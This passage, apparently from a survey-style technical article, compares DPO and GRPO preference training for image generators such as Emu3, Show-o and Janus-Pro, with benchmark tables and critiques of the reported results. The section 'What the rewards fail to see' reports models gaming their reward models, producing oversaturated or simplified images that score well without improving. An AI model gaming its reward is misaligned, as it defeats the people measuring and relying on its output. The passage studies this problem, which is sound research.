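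Suppose the three probabilities of "yes" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the remaining probability in each case goes to "no". Subtracting the probability of "no" from that of "yes" gives 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, and the score is their average, 0.4. The trained model becomes the reference model for the next round, which starts with new prompts and images.

The team ran three rounds with SEED-LLaMA, a model that generates discrete tokens, and with the continuous DreamLLM. It also applied the method to Emu3. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

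| | SEED-LLaMA (discrete) | Emu3 (discrete) | DreamLLM (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench++, color, shape and texture | 19.2 → 39.6 | 44.8 → 59.7 | 22.9 → 39.9 |
| T2I-CompBench++, counts and positions | 20.3 → 25.1 | 32.3 → 36.0 | 23.7 → 27.6 |
| T2I-CompBench++, complex prompts | 21.5 → 28.3 | 31.3 → 33.9 | 23.0 → 26.4 |
| DPG-Bench | 47.1 → 57.3 | 74.2 → 77.5 | 53.9 → 64.2 |
| TIFA | 66.7 → 73.7 | 81.9 → 85.1 | 69.9 → 75.4 |

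All three models improved on every row, most on attributes and much less on counts and positions. Qu and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller gains. The models rarely produce a good image for the harder prompts, so even the chosen image may be wrong, and they also judge such images poorly.

SEED-LLaMA improved most in the first round, when its DPG-Bench score rose from 47.1 to 57.1. Two more rounds raised it only to 57.3. DreamLLM scored 61.0, 64.5 and 64.2 over its three rounds.

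SEED-LLaMA, the discrete model, needed only one preference pair per prompt, made from the best and worst of 10 generated images. DreamLLM used 100 pairs per prompt to stabilize training, made by matching each of the top 10 of 30 generated images with each of the bottom 10. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discrete tokens.

In a control experiment with DreamLLM, the improvement depended on the labels. After one round of training, the score for color, shape and texture rose from 22.9 to 34.9 with labels based on the model's own scores, but only to 23.4 with random scores. Using only the share of "yes" answers raised it to 25.4. With three questions, this share can take only four values, so many of the 30 images would tie, while probabilities still separate them.

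DreamLLM also learned more when the rejected images were clearly bad. Its average score for color, shape and texture was 34.9 when they came from the lowest of the 30 ranks, compared with 26.9 when they came from ranks 14 to 24. But easy pairs had damaged some of the models trained against hallucination, so the best difficulty depends on the task and on how reliable the labels are. A self-grading model probably orders two images correctly more often when the gap between them is large.

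Training on a model's own judgments can also reinforce its blind spots. If the model cannot tell left from right, its preferences about position are noise. The benchmarks use separate models as judges, so the gains are less likely to reflect only the model's agreement with itself. But those judges mostly answer questions about the image too, and Qu and colleagues measured neither FID nor human preference, so their results don't show whether the images look better or worse.

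Scores for the same model can also differ widely between papers. Qu and colleagues measured 74.2 on DPG-Bench for Emu3 before DPO, while the Emu3 team had reported 80.6. This 6.4-point gap is about twice the gain from SILMM, so only comparisons within each paper are meaningful.

### Show-o and images filled in out of order

Show-o, another unified model, generates discrete visual tokens over 18 steps instead of from left to right. It starts with every position masked. At each step, it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked. This is faster than generating one token per step, but the finished image no longer has a single sequence of token probabilities to multiply.

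A masked model can give the same image different probabilities depending on the schedule it uses to fill in the tokens. For example, an image of a bus might have two tokens, both red or both blue with equal frequency. With both tokens masked, a well-trained model gives red a probability of 0.5 at each position. If it fills in both at once, the all-red bus has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it fills in one and then the other, the second is certain to match the first, so the probability is 0.5. Computing the image's exact total probability would require a sum over all the ways the tokens could be filled in.

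Language models that fill in masked text have the same problem. The usual solution, described in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), is to replace the log-probability with a lower bound, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). One way to estimate it is to mask $l$ of the $L$ tokens at random, add up the log-probabilities of the masked ones given the rest, and scale the sum:

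$$\log \pi(z \mid x) \approx \frac{L}{l} \sum_{i\ \mathrm{masked}} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid z_{\mathrm{visible}}, x)$$

If 64 of 256 tokens are masked and their log-probabilities add up to −320, the estimate is 4 × −320 = −1,280. A different random mask might give −310 and an estimate of −1,240. That difference of 40 is much larger than a log-ratio of 5, so it helps to use the same mask for the policy and the reference model. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) applies DPO to ELBO estimates in this way, with β = 0.1, for a family of language models with up to 100 billion parameters. The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the log-ratio, so the implicit reward is approximate.

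Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to Show-o in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning). They reason that the DPO objective carries over directly because Show-o also learns with a cross-entropy loss. In describing the training, they do not specify how they computed the probability of an image whose tokens have no fixed order.

The prompts for the preference pairs came from filling GenEval's six templates with 200 everyday objects and their colors, listed by GPT-4. This gave 13,000 prompts, and any that also appear in the GenEval test were removed. Show-o generated about 50 images per prompt, each labeled "yes" or "no" for whether it matched the prompt. Randomly pairing "yes" and "no" images from the same prompt gave 10,000 pairs, and the model was then trained on them for one epoch. For a second round, the trained model generated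 new images, which gave 7,000 more pairs.

The paper also tests selection at generation time, in which a reward model picks the best of 20 images. These are the results on GenEval:

| Show-o | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colors of specific objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| DPO, one round | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
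| DPO, two rounds | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| No DPO, best of 20 images | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| DPO, two rounds, and best of 20 images | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

DPO alone raised the score from 0.53 to 0.65. The 24-point gain in the paper's abstract also includes selection with a more elaborate reward model. After two rounds, DPO slightly outperforms selection alone, and a user then needs to generate only one image instead of 20. DPO nearly quadrupled the score for position but barely changed the score for counting, which selection raised from 0.49 to 0.65.

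After DPO, GenEval scores rose for Show-o but fell for Emu3, most likely because their training data was labeled differently. Guo and colleagues trained Show-o on prompts from GenEval's own templates, with labels for whether the image matched the prompt. Emu3's prompts came from users, and its voters also scored visual appeal. Both models improved on the criteria used to label their data. The Show-o result is good evidence that DPO can teach a model to place and color objects correctly, but weaker evidence of a general improvement, because the training prompts closely resemble the test.

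### Removing unwanted content with contrasting pairs

DPO can also train a generator to avoid certain images. *VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to remove artistic styles, objects and nudity from LlamaGen, the autoregressive generator whose tokenizer Janus-Pro uses. The method, Visual Contrast Exploitation, builds pairs that differ mainly in the unwanted content.

LlamaGen generates images that contain the target style or object, such as a portrait in the style of Van Gogh. A vision-language model then captions each image, leaving out everything specific to the style, and LlamaGen generates a second image from that caption. The second image is the chosen output and the first is the rejected one. There are 800 such pairs per category. For objects, LlamaGen generates the chosen images from the prompt "a picture" instead of a caption.

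The matching content is important because the model unlearned too much when the team generated the chosen images from an empty prompt. When prompted for Rembrandt's painting of a couple embracing, it produced an image with neither his style nor the couple.

Han and colleagues report that training collapsed with the plain DPO loss. They think summing log-probabilities over so many image tokens makes the gradients vary too much, so they divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens. They also drop words from the prompt at random so that the model does not associate the unwanted content with one exact wording.

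When all images are the same size, this averaging just divides β by the number of tokens. With 576 tokens, a β of 0.1 becomes about 0.00017. With β this small, the gradient weight stays close to 0.5 and the reference model barely constrains the policy, so the length of training determines how far the policy moves. The team trained for 30 steps to remove a style, 50 to remove an object and 500 to remove nudity. A plain sum with a suitably small β should be just as stable, but the team did not test one.

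In their own comparison, plain DPO does not always seem to collapse. The "target" columns give the CLIP similarity between the model's images and the style it should forget, so lower is better. The "others" columns give the similarity between images in other artists' styles and their prompts, so higher is better.

| LlamaGen | Rembrandt, target | Rembrandt, others | Warhol, target | Warhol, others |
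|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.77 | 28.34 | 27.24 | 27.37 |
| Plain DPO | 21.34 | 27.30 | 25.14 | 27.94 |
| DPO with dropped words | 21.29 | 27.73 | 24.43 | 27.27 |
| DPO with dropped words and averaging | 20.25 | 26.85 | 21.74 | 26.92 |

Plain DPO removed most of the Rembrandt style and preserved the other styles slightly better than the full method did. It removed much less of the Warhol style, and averaging made a large difference there.

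On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 269 nude body parts in LlamaGen's output before training and 46 afterwards. Fine-tuning that mapped unsafe prompts to harmless images left 187. An existing method that edits the model's internal representations reduced the count to 47, but it clearly damaged the styles the model was supposed to keep.

Removing objects had larger side effects. The team trained five models, each to forget a different object, and used CLIP to sort the resulting images into the five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the model trained to forget cars, CLIP correctly classified 5% of the "automobile" images and 97% of the others. For the model trained to forget horses, it correctly classified 11% of the horse images and 62% of the others, so that model had also become much worse at drawing the other objects.

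## How DPO compares with online reinforcement learning for image generation

The DPO runs on Emu3, SEED-LLaMA and Show-o used images that existed before a round of training began. Online reinforcement learning generates new images at every step, so the model learns from the mistakes it currently makes. GRPO is the usual online algorithm for visual tokens.

### GRPO on visual tokens

A training step has four parts. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, used these settings for Janus-Pro-7B:

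1. Sample. The current policy generates 8 images for each of 8 prompts, with a guidance scale of 5.
2. Score. The tokenizer's decoder turns each token sequence into pixels, and a reward function gives the image a score $R_i$.
3. Normalize. Within the group of $G$ images for one prompt, each score becomes an advantage:

   $$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

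4. Update. The optimizer adjusts the policy to increase

   $$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the image. All 576 tokens of an image have the same advantage. If it is positive, the objective pushes up each token's probability, but with ε = 0.2 this push stops once the token is 20% more likely than when it was sampled. The KL term is the same penalty as in RLHF.

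Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.255, so the GRPO advantages are +1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. DPO with best-against-worst pairs would keep only the first and last images and ignore the size of the gap between them. GRPO uses the relative gaps but discards their overall scale. Scores of 0.504, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.497 give the same advantages, so when the images are about equally good, GRPO amplifies any noise in the reward. If all four scores are equal, the advantages are zero and only the KL term affects the update.

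### A comparison with matched computing time

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*. They trained Janus-Pro with DPO and with GRPO, an online method, on 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench. For DPO, the model generated four images per prompt before training, and the images that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed the preference pair. GRPO used groups of four images and the same reward models.

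With HPS, a reward model that predicts human preferences, DPO and GRPO each took about three hours on eight A100 GPUs. For DPO, generating images took 1.5 hours, scoring them 0.8 and training 0.7. The preference pairs can be reused, so a second DPO run with a different β takes another 0.7 hours, while a second GRPO run takes the full three.

The team tested each model on T2I-CompBench, whose prompts resemble the training prompts, and on GenEval, whose short prompts follow a different template. ImageReward also predicts human preferences. UnifiedReward and the outcome reward model (ORM) from Guo and colleagues' Show-o work are multimodal language models that evaluate images.

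| Reward model | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 55.1 | 53.1 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own scorers | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

On T2I-CompBench, DPO was ahead with every reward model, by 5.0 points on average. On GenEval, GRPO was ahead with every reward model, by 1.2 points on average, and DPO with HPS or ImageReward finished slightly below the untrained model. (The paper mixes units. Its average DPO advantage of 11.53% and its largest GRPO advantage of 2.42% are relative gains, while its largest DPO advantage, 7.8%, is a difference in points.)

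The first result is much better supported than the second. GenEval has about 550 prompts, so a score near 78 has a standard error on the order of one point, and the paper reports only one score per setting. GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of an advantage, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share the same prompts and starting model.

The study gave both methods the same computing time but did not match their distance from the reference model, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had compared DPO with PPO at equal KL divergence. If DPO moved the policy further than GRPO in three hours, it should gain more on familiar prompts and lose more on unfamiliar ones, which is the pattern in the table. A DPO run that stayed closer to the reference model might then score like GRPO. Plotting both scores against KL divergence would show whether distance explains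 the difference.

### How much the reward model explains

One of the five rewards is T2I-CompBench's own set of scorers. DPO reached its highest score on that benchmark, 57.8, when trained with these scorers, and part of this gain may come from learning what they rate highly. DPO still scored between 53.9 and 55.7 with the other four rewards, so most of the improvement does not depend on training with the benchmark's scorers. GRPO, by contrast, did better with the ORM than with the benchmark's scorers.

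The training prompts also come from the benchmark. T2I-CompBench++ has 8,000 prompts, of which 2,400 are for testing, so the 5,600 training prompts are presumably the rest, which would mean the test prompts were new to the model. The test prompts still share categories and phrasing with the training prompts, so the T2I-CompBench columns measure improvement on prompts similar to those used in training.

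Tong and colleagues tested how well the reward models generalize to GenEval by using each one to select the best of four images. The scores were 82.1 with HPS, 82.4 with ImageReward and 84.5 with UnifiedReward. The order is the same after DPO and after GRPO, and they conclude that a reward model that generalizes better may produce a policy that does too. But with only three reward models, two of them almost tied, the results show little more than that UnifiedReward was the best each time.

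In the same results, picking the best of four images without any preference training beat every trained model on GenEval, where the highest score was 81.0. Training can still be worthwhile, because selection requires generating and scoring four images for every request. But a reward model good enough to train on can also be used directly to select images.

### More images, more prompts and repeated rounds

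Tong and colleagues then scaled up the HPS runs in three ways. Doubling any one of them roughly doubled the computing time. In each repeated round, DPO generated and scored new pairs, and both methods used the latest policy as their new reference model.

| HPS reward | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 images per prompt, one round | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
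| 8 images per prompt | 55.2 | 51.1 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| 12 images per prompt | 54.4 | 51.9 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| 16 images per prompt | 52.9 | 52.0 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| Twice as many prompts | 54.1 | 50.7 | 78.9 | 80.3 |
| Three times as many prompts | 54.3 | 51.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| One more round | 55.1 | 50.7 | 77.6 | 79.4 |
| Two more rounds | 55.2 | 51.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| Three more rounds | 55.3 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

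(The paper's table prints 55.17 as DPO's GenEval score with eight images, a copy of its T2I-CompBench score. The text and the category scores give 79.2.)

For DPO, eight images per prompt were better than four, but sixteen were worse than four on both benchmarks. A likely reason is that the best and worst of sixteen images have the most extreme reward scores, and extreme scores often include large errors. If HPS overrates saturated colors, a larger pool is more likely to contain an image that wins because of them. GRPO averages over the whole group, so a larger group gives it a steadier baseline, and its T2I-CompBench score kept rising with group size.

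More prompts helped DPO on both benchmarks, especially GenEval, where tripling them raised the score from slightly below that of the model before DPO to 1.2 points above it. GPT-4o wrote the extra prompts in the benchmark's categories.

Repeated rounds raised DPO's T2I-CompBench score by 1.4 points in total, nearly all of it in the first extra round. After two rounds, its generalization score fell by 0.7 points, which is within the noise, and remained slightly above the single-round score. The paper describes this decline as significant. GRPO's GenEval score fell by about a point over three rounds.

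### Longer GRPO runs and training collapse

Three hours is a short run for GRPO. Ma and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B for 1,600 steps, which at 64 images per step comes to about 100,000 images, compared with 22,400 in Tong and colleagues' basic setting. They used two rewards. The first applies GenEval's own rules, and the second mixes HPS with an object detector and a question-answering model. The T2I-CompBench column averages the same six categories that Tong and colleagues used:

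| Janus-Pro-7B | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.78 | 38.9 | 0.76 |
| GRPO, GenEval reward | 0.86 | 44.5 | 0.67 |
| STAGE, GenEval reward | 0.88 | 47.1 | 0.80 |
| GRPO, mixed reward | 0.79 | 53.1 | 0.93 |
| STAGE, mixed reward | 0.81 | 53.5 | 0.98 |

With the mixed reward, plain GRPO reached 53.1 on T2I-CompBench, close to the 53.9 that DPO reached in three hours with the HPS reward. DPO's advantage on this benchmark may therefore be mostly speed, although the two runs used different rewards. The choice of reward largely determined which benchmark improved. Training on GenEval's rules raised the GenEval score by 8 points but lowered the ImageReward score, a sign that the images had become less appealing.

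STAGE, by Ma and colleagues, modifies GRPO to address two causes of instability. The first is that images generated for the same prompt often share much of their background. If one image has a positive advantage and another a negative one, GRPO raises the probability of the tokens for a patch of sky in the first and lowers it for a nearly identical patch in the second. STAGE compares the codebook vectors at each position across images with opposite advantages. Where the vectors are similar, it shrinks the advantage and strengthens the KL penalty.

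The second cause is entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. GenEval's rules often give every acceptable image the same score, and Ma and colleagues found that entropy then fluctuates and the policy drifts. They add a bonus to the top-scoring images in each group:

$$R^{\mathrm{ent}}_i = \frac{1}{1 + (\mathcal{H}_{\mathrm{ref}} - \mathcal{H}_\theta)^2}$$

The two entropies are those of the reference model and the policy on image $i$, and the bonus has a weight of 0.4. If three images all score 1 and their entropy gaps are 0, 0.5 and 1, their new scores are 1.40, 1.32 and 1.20, so they can be ranked again. Giving the bonus to all images made training less stable, because it could favor bad images with the right entropy.

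The largest changes were in the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, where plain GRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.64 to 0.57. Adding the entropy bonus raised the score to 0.78 instead, and the full method raised it to 0.80. These runs used the same settings as the 7-billion-parameter model, so a lower learning rate might also have prevented the drop. The starting score of 0.64 is also well below the 0.73 that other papers report for this model, which makes the improvement look larger.

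*AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the other early test of GRPO on visual tokens, trained LlamaGen with combined rewards for fit to the prompt, image quality and realism. The GenEval score rose only from 0.306 to 0.324, and leaving out any one reward put it below the starting score. The total reward kept rising throughout training while the images got worse, so the team evaluated the text-to-image model after only 300 steps.

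Yuan and colleagues also measured variety, using a version of LlamaGen that generates images of ImageNet categories. Recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with GRPO and to 0.32 when they removed the KL penalty. FID worsened from 5.5 to 5.9 with GRPO and to 7.8 without the penalty. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (Chiang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested two alternatives to the KL divergence, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which it recommends. On Janus-7B the differences were tiny (for example, HPS scores of 0.2872 and 0.2881 on GenEval's prompts), so having a penalty seems to matter more than which divergence it uses.

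*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) refines GRPO by giving different tokens different credit. With GenEval's rules as the reward, it raises Janus-Pro-7B's GenEval score from 0.80 to 0.89. Emu3 was trained with DPO, but its successor, Emu3.5, was trained with GRPO. *Emu3.5* describes using 8 samples per prompt and many rewards on a common scale from 1 to 10. The average reward rose from about 4.5 to over 7.1. Neither project includes a DPO run for comparison, and a rising reward is weak evidence of better images.

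### What the rewards fail to see

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a model can gain reward without improving. They trained Janus-Pro-1B with one reward at a time. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images that matched the prompt less well, and the run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training with an object detector or the ORM produced simple scenes with the object in the center, and scores for visual appeal fell. No reward prevented malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs or impossible tennis rackets.

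The team then tested the reward models on 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one clean and one with a visible defect. Counting ties as half, HPS preferred the clean image 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. ImageReward preferred it 68% of the time, UnifiedReward 65% and the ORM 56%. Tong and colleagues used all four to train both methods. DPO is also affected, because HPS's errors carry over into the preference labels it produces. But DPO has less opportunity to exploit those errors, since its policy can't search during training for new images that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Neither GenEval nor T2I-CompBench tests for malformed objects, so the main comparison can't show which method produces fewer of them.

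As a remedy, Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to refine a prompt for a vision-language model that checks images for defects. The model preferred the clean image 80% of the time. Adding this check to the HPS reward raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

### Better pairs for offline training

Offline methods have improved as well. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,000 pairs of best and worst images that Janus-Pro-7B had generated and judged with SILMM's procedure. In many pairs, both images got the same parts of the prompt right and the same parts wrong, so the label carried no useful information.

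The method deliberately creates a difference between the chosen and rejected images. The model alters a prompt slightly, for instance by swapping two colors, and adds the same background details to both versions. It generates the chosen image from the original prompt and the rejected image from the altered one, then answers questions about both to filter out failures. Training uses SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, with more weight on tokens that belong to objects, and adds the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen images.

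| Janus-Pro-7B | T2I-CompBench++, color, shape and texture | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.418 | 0.796 |
| SimPO | 0.779 | 0.785 |
| SimPO and next-token loss | 0.755 | 0.827 |
| Full method | 0.756 | 0.831 |

Training with the preference loss alone produced the same pattern Tong and colleagues saw with DPO, a large gain on prompts like those in training and a slight loss on GenEval. Adding the next-token loss lowered the score on the training-like prompts by 2 points and raised the GenEval score by 4. Weak generalization can therefore be avoided when training on fixed pairs. Oh and colleagues report results comparable to two GRPO-based methods with much less computation. One full round took 20 hours on eight A100s, of which training took only 1.8 hours and making and judging the data took the rest.

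### Choosing between them

DPO is the practical choice when the judgments come from people. Raters can label a batch of images over a week, but they can't score 64 new ones at each of 1,600 training steps. DPO also suits a team that wants to try many settings, since the team only has to build the pairs once. The results above support using about eight candidate images per prompt, prompts as varied as the intended use, and a test set that differs from the training prompts. The number of pairs probably matters too, since Tong and colleagues had 5,600, while Rao and Rachuri saw no gain on the same model with a few hundred.

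GRPO seems the better choice when a program can check the result. With GenEval's rules as the reward, plain GRPO raised Janus-Pro-7B's counting score from 0.56 to 0.82, whereas DPO barely improved counting in Show-o. With a text-recognition reward, GRPO raised Janus-Pro-7B's score for rendering written words from 0.21 to 0.46. However, GRPO runs are less stable and need a KL penalty, early stopping and at least one quality measure that is not part of the reward.

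The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats DPO and online reinforcement learning as two regimes of one family. They can also be used together. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes running DPO first and then about 500 steps of GRPO, with the DPO model as the reference. Ovis-Image, however, generates images by denoising, not from visual tokens.

Another option is to keep the DPO loss but generate new pairs during training, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for text. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that, for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPO on newly generated pairs beat the original model in 60–83% of comparisons, depending on the metric, compared with 57–73% for DPO on a fixed dataset. The closest equivalent for visual tokens is the work of Tong and colleagues, who trained in repeated rounds but replaced the pairs only three times.

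## Training answers and images together in one model

A unified model such as Janus-Pro can learn from both kinds of preference pair in one run. The two DPO losses have the same form, so the simplest joint loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{joint}} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answers}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{images}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answers}}$ is the DPO loss for pairs of answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{images}}$ is the DPO loss for pairs of images, and the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Both losses start at ln 2, so the joint loss does too, for any $w$. A falling joint loss does not show which task is improving, so logging the two losses separately is useful.

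Janus-Pro has separate encoders and output heads for the two tasks, so they share only the transformer. If lowering the two losses requires opposite changes to the transformer's weights, improving the model on one task makes it worse on the other.

### A joint DPO experiment on Janus-Pro

Rao and Rachuri tested this with the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. They used the data described earlier, which has 1,300 pairs of answers and 288 pairs of a real photograph and a generated image. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 on all the transformer's projection matrices, along with the image head, and froze the encoders. They used β = 0.1, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a batch size of 1. They trained for 1,000 steps, which is less than one pass over the answer pairs and about three and a half over the image pairs. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

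The seven strategies were training on answers only, training on images only, a joint loss with equal weights, three ways of rebalancing the weights, and PCGrad. PCGrad is an existing method for training on conflicting tasks. When two tasks' gradients partly oppose each other, it removes the opposing part from each.

### The direction and size of the gradients

Before training, Rao and Rachuri computed the gradients of both losses on individual pairs, 200 of each kind. They compared the gradients' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between the two tasks was −0.0001 and 47.5% of the values were negative, so the two losses did not conflict on average.

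In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine averaged −0.003, and 80% of the values were negative. Gradients from single pairs are mostly noise, which pulls any cosine toward zero. In the larger model, gradients from two different answer pairs had an average cosine of only 0.04, and gradients from two different image pairs 0.006. With this much noise, a cosine of −0.19 between the two tasks' average gradients would appear as about −0.003 in single pairs. If the smaller model is equally noisy, its tasks may conflict noticeably. The same correction for noise leaves the larger model's cosine close to zero.

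Jiang, Luo and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Layers*, found that conflict can also depend on the position in the image. The average cosine between the image and understanding gradients was −0.18 for the first quarter of the visual tokens, which fix the layout, and −0.02 for the last quarter, which fill in texture. They remove the opposing part of the image gradient only at positions with high conflict. Janus-Pro is a special case because its understanding branch bypasses the visual tokens.

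The image gradient was also on average about 14 times as long as the answer gradient in the larger model and 11 times as long in the smaller one. Rao and Rachuri attribute this to the number of tokens, 576 for an image and 30 to 100 for an answer. If the average answer has 65 tokens, an image has about 9 times as many. Token count is probably not the only cause, since the length of a sum of unrelated vectors grows only with the square root of their number, which would make the image gradient about 3 times as long. A token's gradient is also larger when the model gave that token a low probability, and visual tokens are usually much harder to predict than words.

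Suppose the answer gradient has length 1 and the image gradient has length 14, at right angles to it. With equal weights, the answer gradient supplies about 7% of the two lengths combined, and the sum of the gradients points only 4 degrees away from the image gradient. The image gradient does not cancel any of the answer gradient, but the optimizer shrinks the answer part when it rescales the sum. If clipping shortens the sum to length 1, the answer part shrinks to 0.07. Adam's rescaling has a similar effect.

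The remedy is to give the answer loss more weight. With 576 visual tokens and a typical answer of 50 text tokens, the ratio of lengths suggests

$$w = \frac{576}{576 + 50} = 0.92$$

The weighted gradients then have lengths of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 and 0.08 × 14 = 1.12, which are nearly equal. Rao and Rachuri also tried measuring the gradients every 50 steps and resetting the weights to equalize the weighted lengths. The answer weight settled at about 0.93 by step 200, so measuring the gradients adds little to the simple formula. Their third version fixed the weight at 0.93 from the start.

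### Results for answers and images

The VQA score in this experiment counts how many details from human-written captions an answer mentions, on a scale from 0 to 6. CLIPScore measures how well a generated image fits its prompt. The first row gives the scores before training, and the others give changes from them:

| | 7B, VQA score | 7B, CLIPScore | 1B, VQA score | 1B, CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
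| Before training | 2.49 | 26.87 | 2.57 | 25.10 |
| Answers only | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| Images only | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Joint, equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Joint, PCGrad | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.48 |
| Joint, weights from measured gradients | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |
| Joint, weights from token counts | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.69 |
| Joint, fixed weight of 0.93 | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.65 |

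Answer-only DPO raised the larger model's VQA score by 0.26 (p = 0.005). Rao and Rachuri compared nine methods on three metrics, and correcting for that many tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0019, so the gain is not significant after correction. Answers also grew from 54 to 63 words on average, and without the parts of the score that depend directly on length, the gain was 0.15. The training labels were based on a similar overlap with captions, so the gain mainly shows that the model learned what the labels rewarded. On 500 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.4%, which is within sampling error.

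Their hallucination test failed because every version of the model, including the one before training, answered "no" to almost every POPE-style question. *PairUni* (Zheng, Teng and colleagues, 2025) lists a normal POPE score of 87.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model before training, so the test probably failed because of how the questions were posed or the answers were read.

Rebalancing produced no statistically detectable benefit on held-out questions. In the larger model, the three rebalanced runs gained 0.01 to 0.04 points, each with p above 0.6, while the run with equal weights lost 0.01 points. Rao and Rachuri stress this contrast, but it isn't significant either, since the largest difference is 0.05 points with a standard error of about 0.07. In the smaller model, rebalancing hardly changed the VQA score and lowered CLIPScore further.

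The training losses support rebalancing more strongly. With equal weights, the larger model's joint loss started and ended at 0.693. With a fixed answer weight of 0.93, it ended at 0.578. If the image part stayed near ln 2, the answer part fell to about 0.57, so the model learned something about the answers. But answer-only training reached a loss of 0.219. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length should each contribute about 71% of the length of a step, so the imbalance in gradient size does not explain the whole gap between joint and answer-only training.

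Training one adapter for answers and another for images avoids the interference and keeps the full gain of 0.26. Rao and Rachuri treat this as an ideal case that users could not deploy, because the system has to identify which task it is doing. In Janus-Pro, however, the task already determines the encoder and the output head, so switching the adapter as well should be easy. Averaging the weights of the two adapters left the VQA score 0.01 below its starting value.

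### Why the image loss stayed near ln 2

Image-only DPO on the larger model ended at a loss of 0.691 and did not detectably change any measure of the model's images. Rao and Rachuri attribute this to discrete visual tokens. They argue that image quality depends on all 576 tokens together, while DPO adds up one term per token, and no single term carries enough information. They take the final loss as evidence that the model gives chosen and rejected images nearly equal probabilities, and they conclude that more data would not help.

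The loss does not support this reading, because it starts at ln 2 whatever probabilities the model gives the two images. A loss that stays at ln 2 shows that the policy has not moved, but doesn't explain why.

A final loss of 0.691 corresponds to a margin of about 0.004. With β = 0.1, the chosen images had gained about 0.04 in total log-probability over the rejected ones across 576 tokens. An average gain of 0.01 per token would have lowered the loss to 0.446. Rao and Rachuri also report a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.041 per image after image-only training, compared with 3.84 per answer after answer-only training. They estimated both on the preference data instead of on fresh samples. These figures show that the adapter can learn, but otherwise they confirm only that the image policy barely changed.

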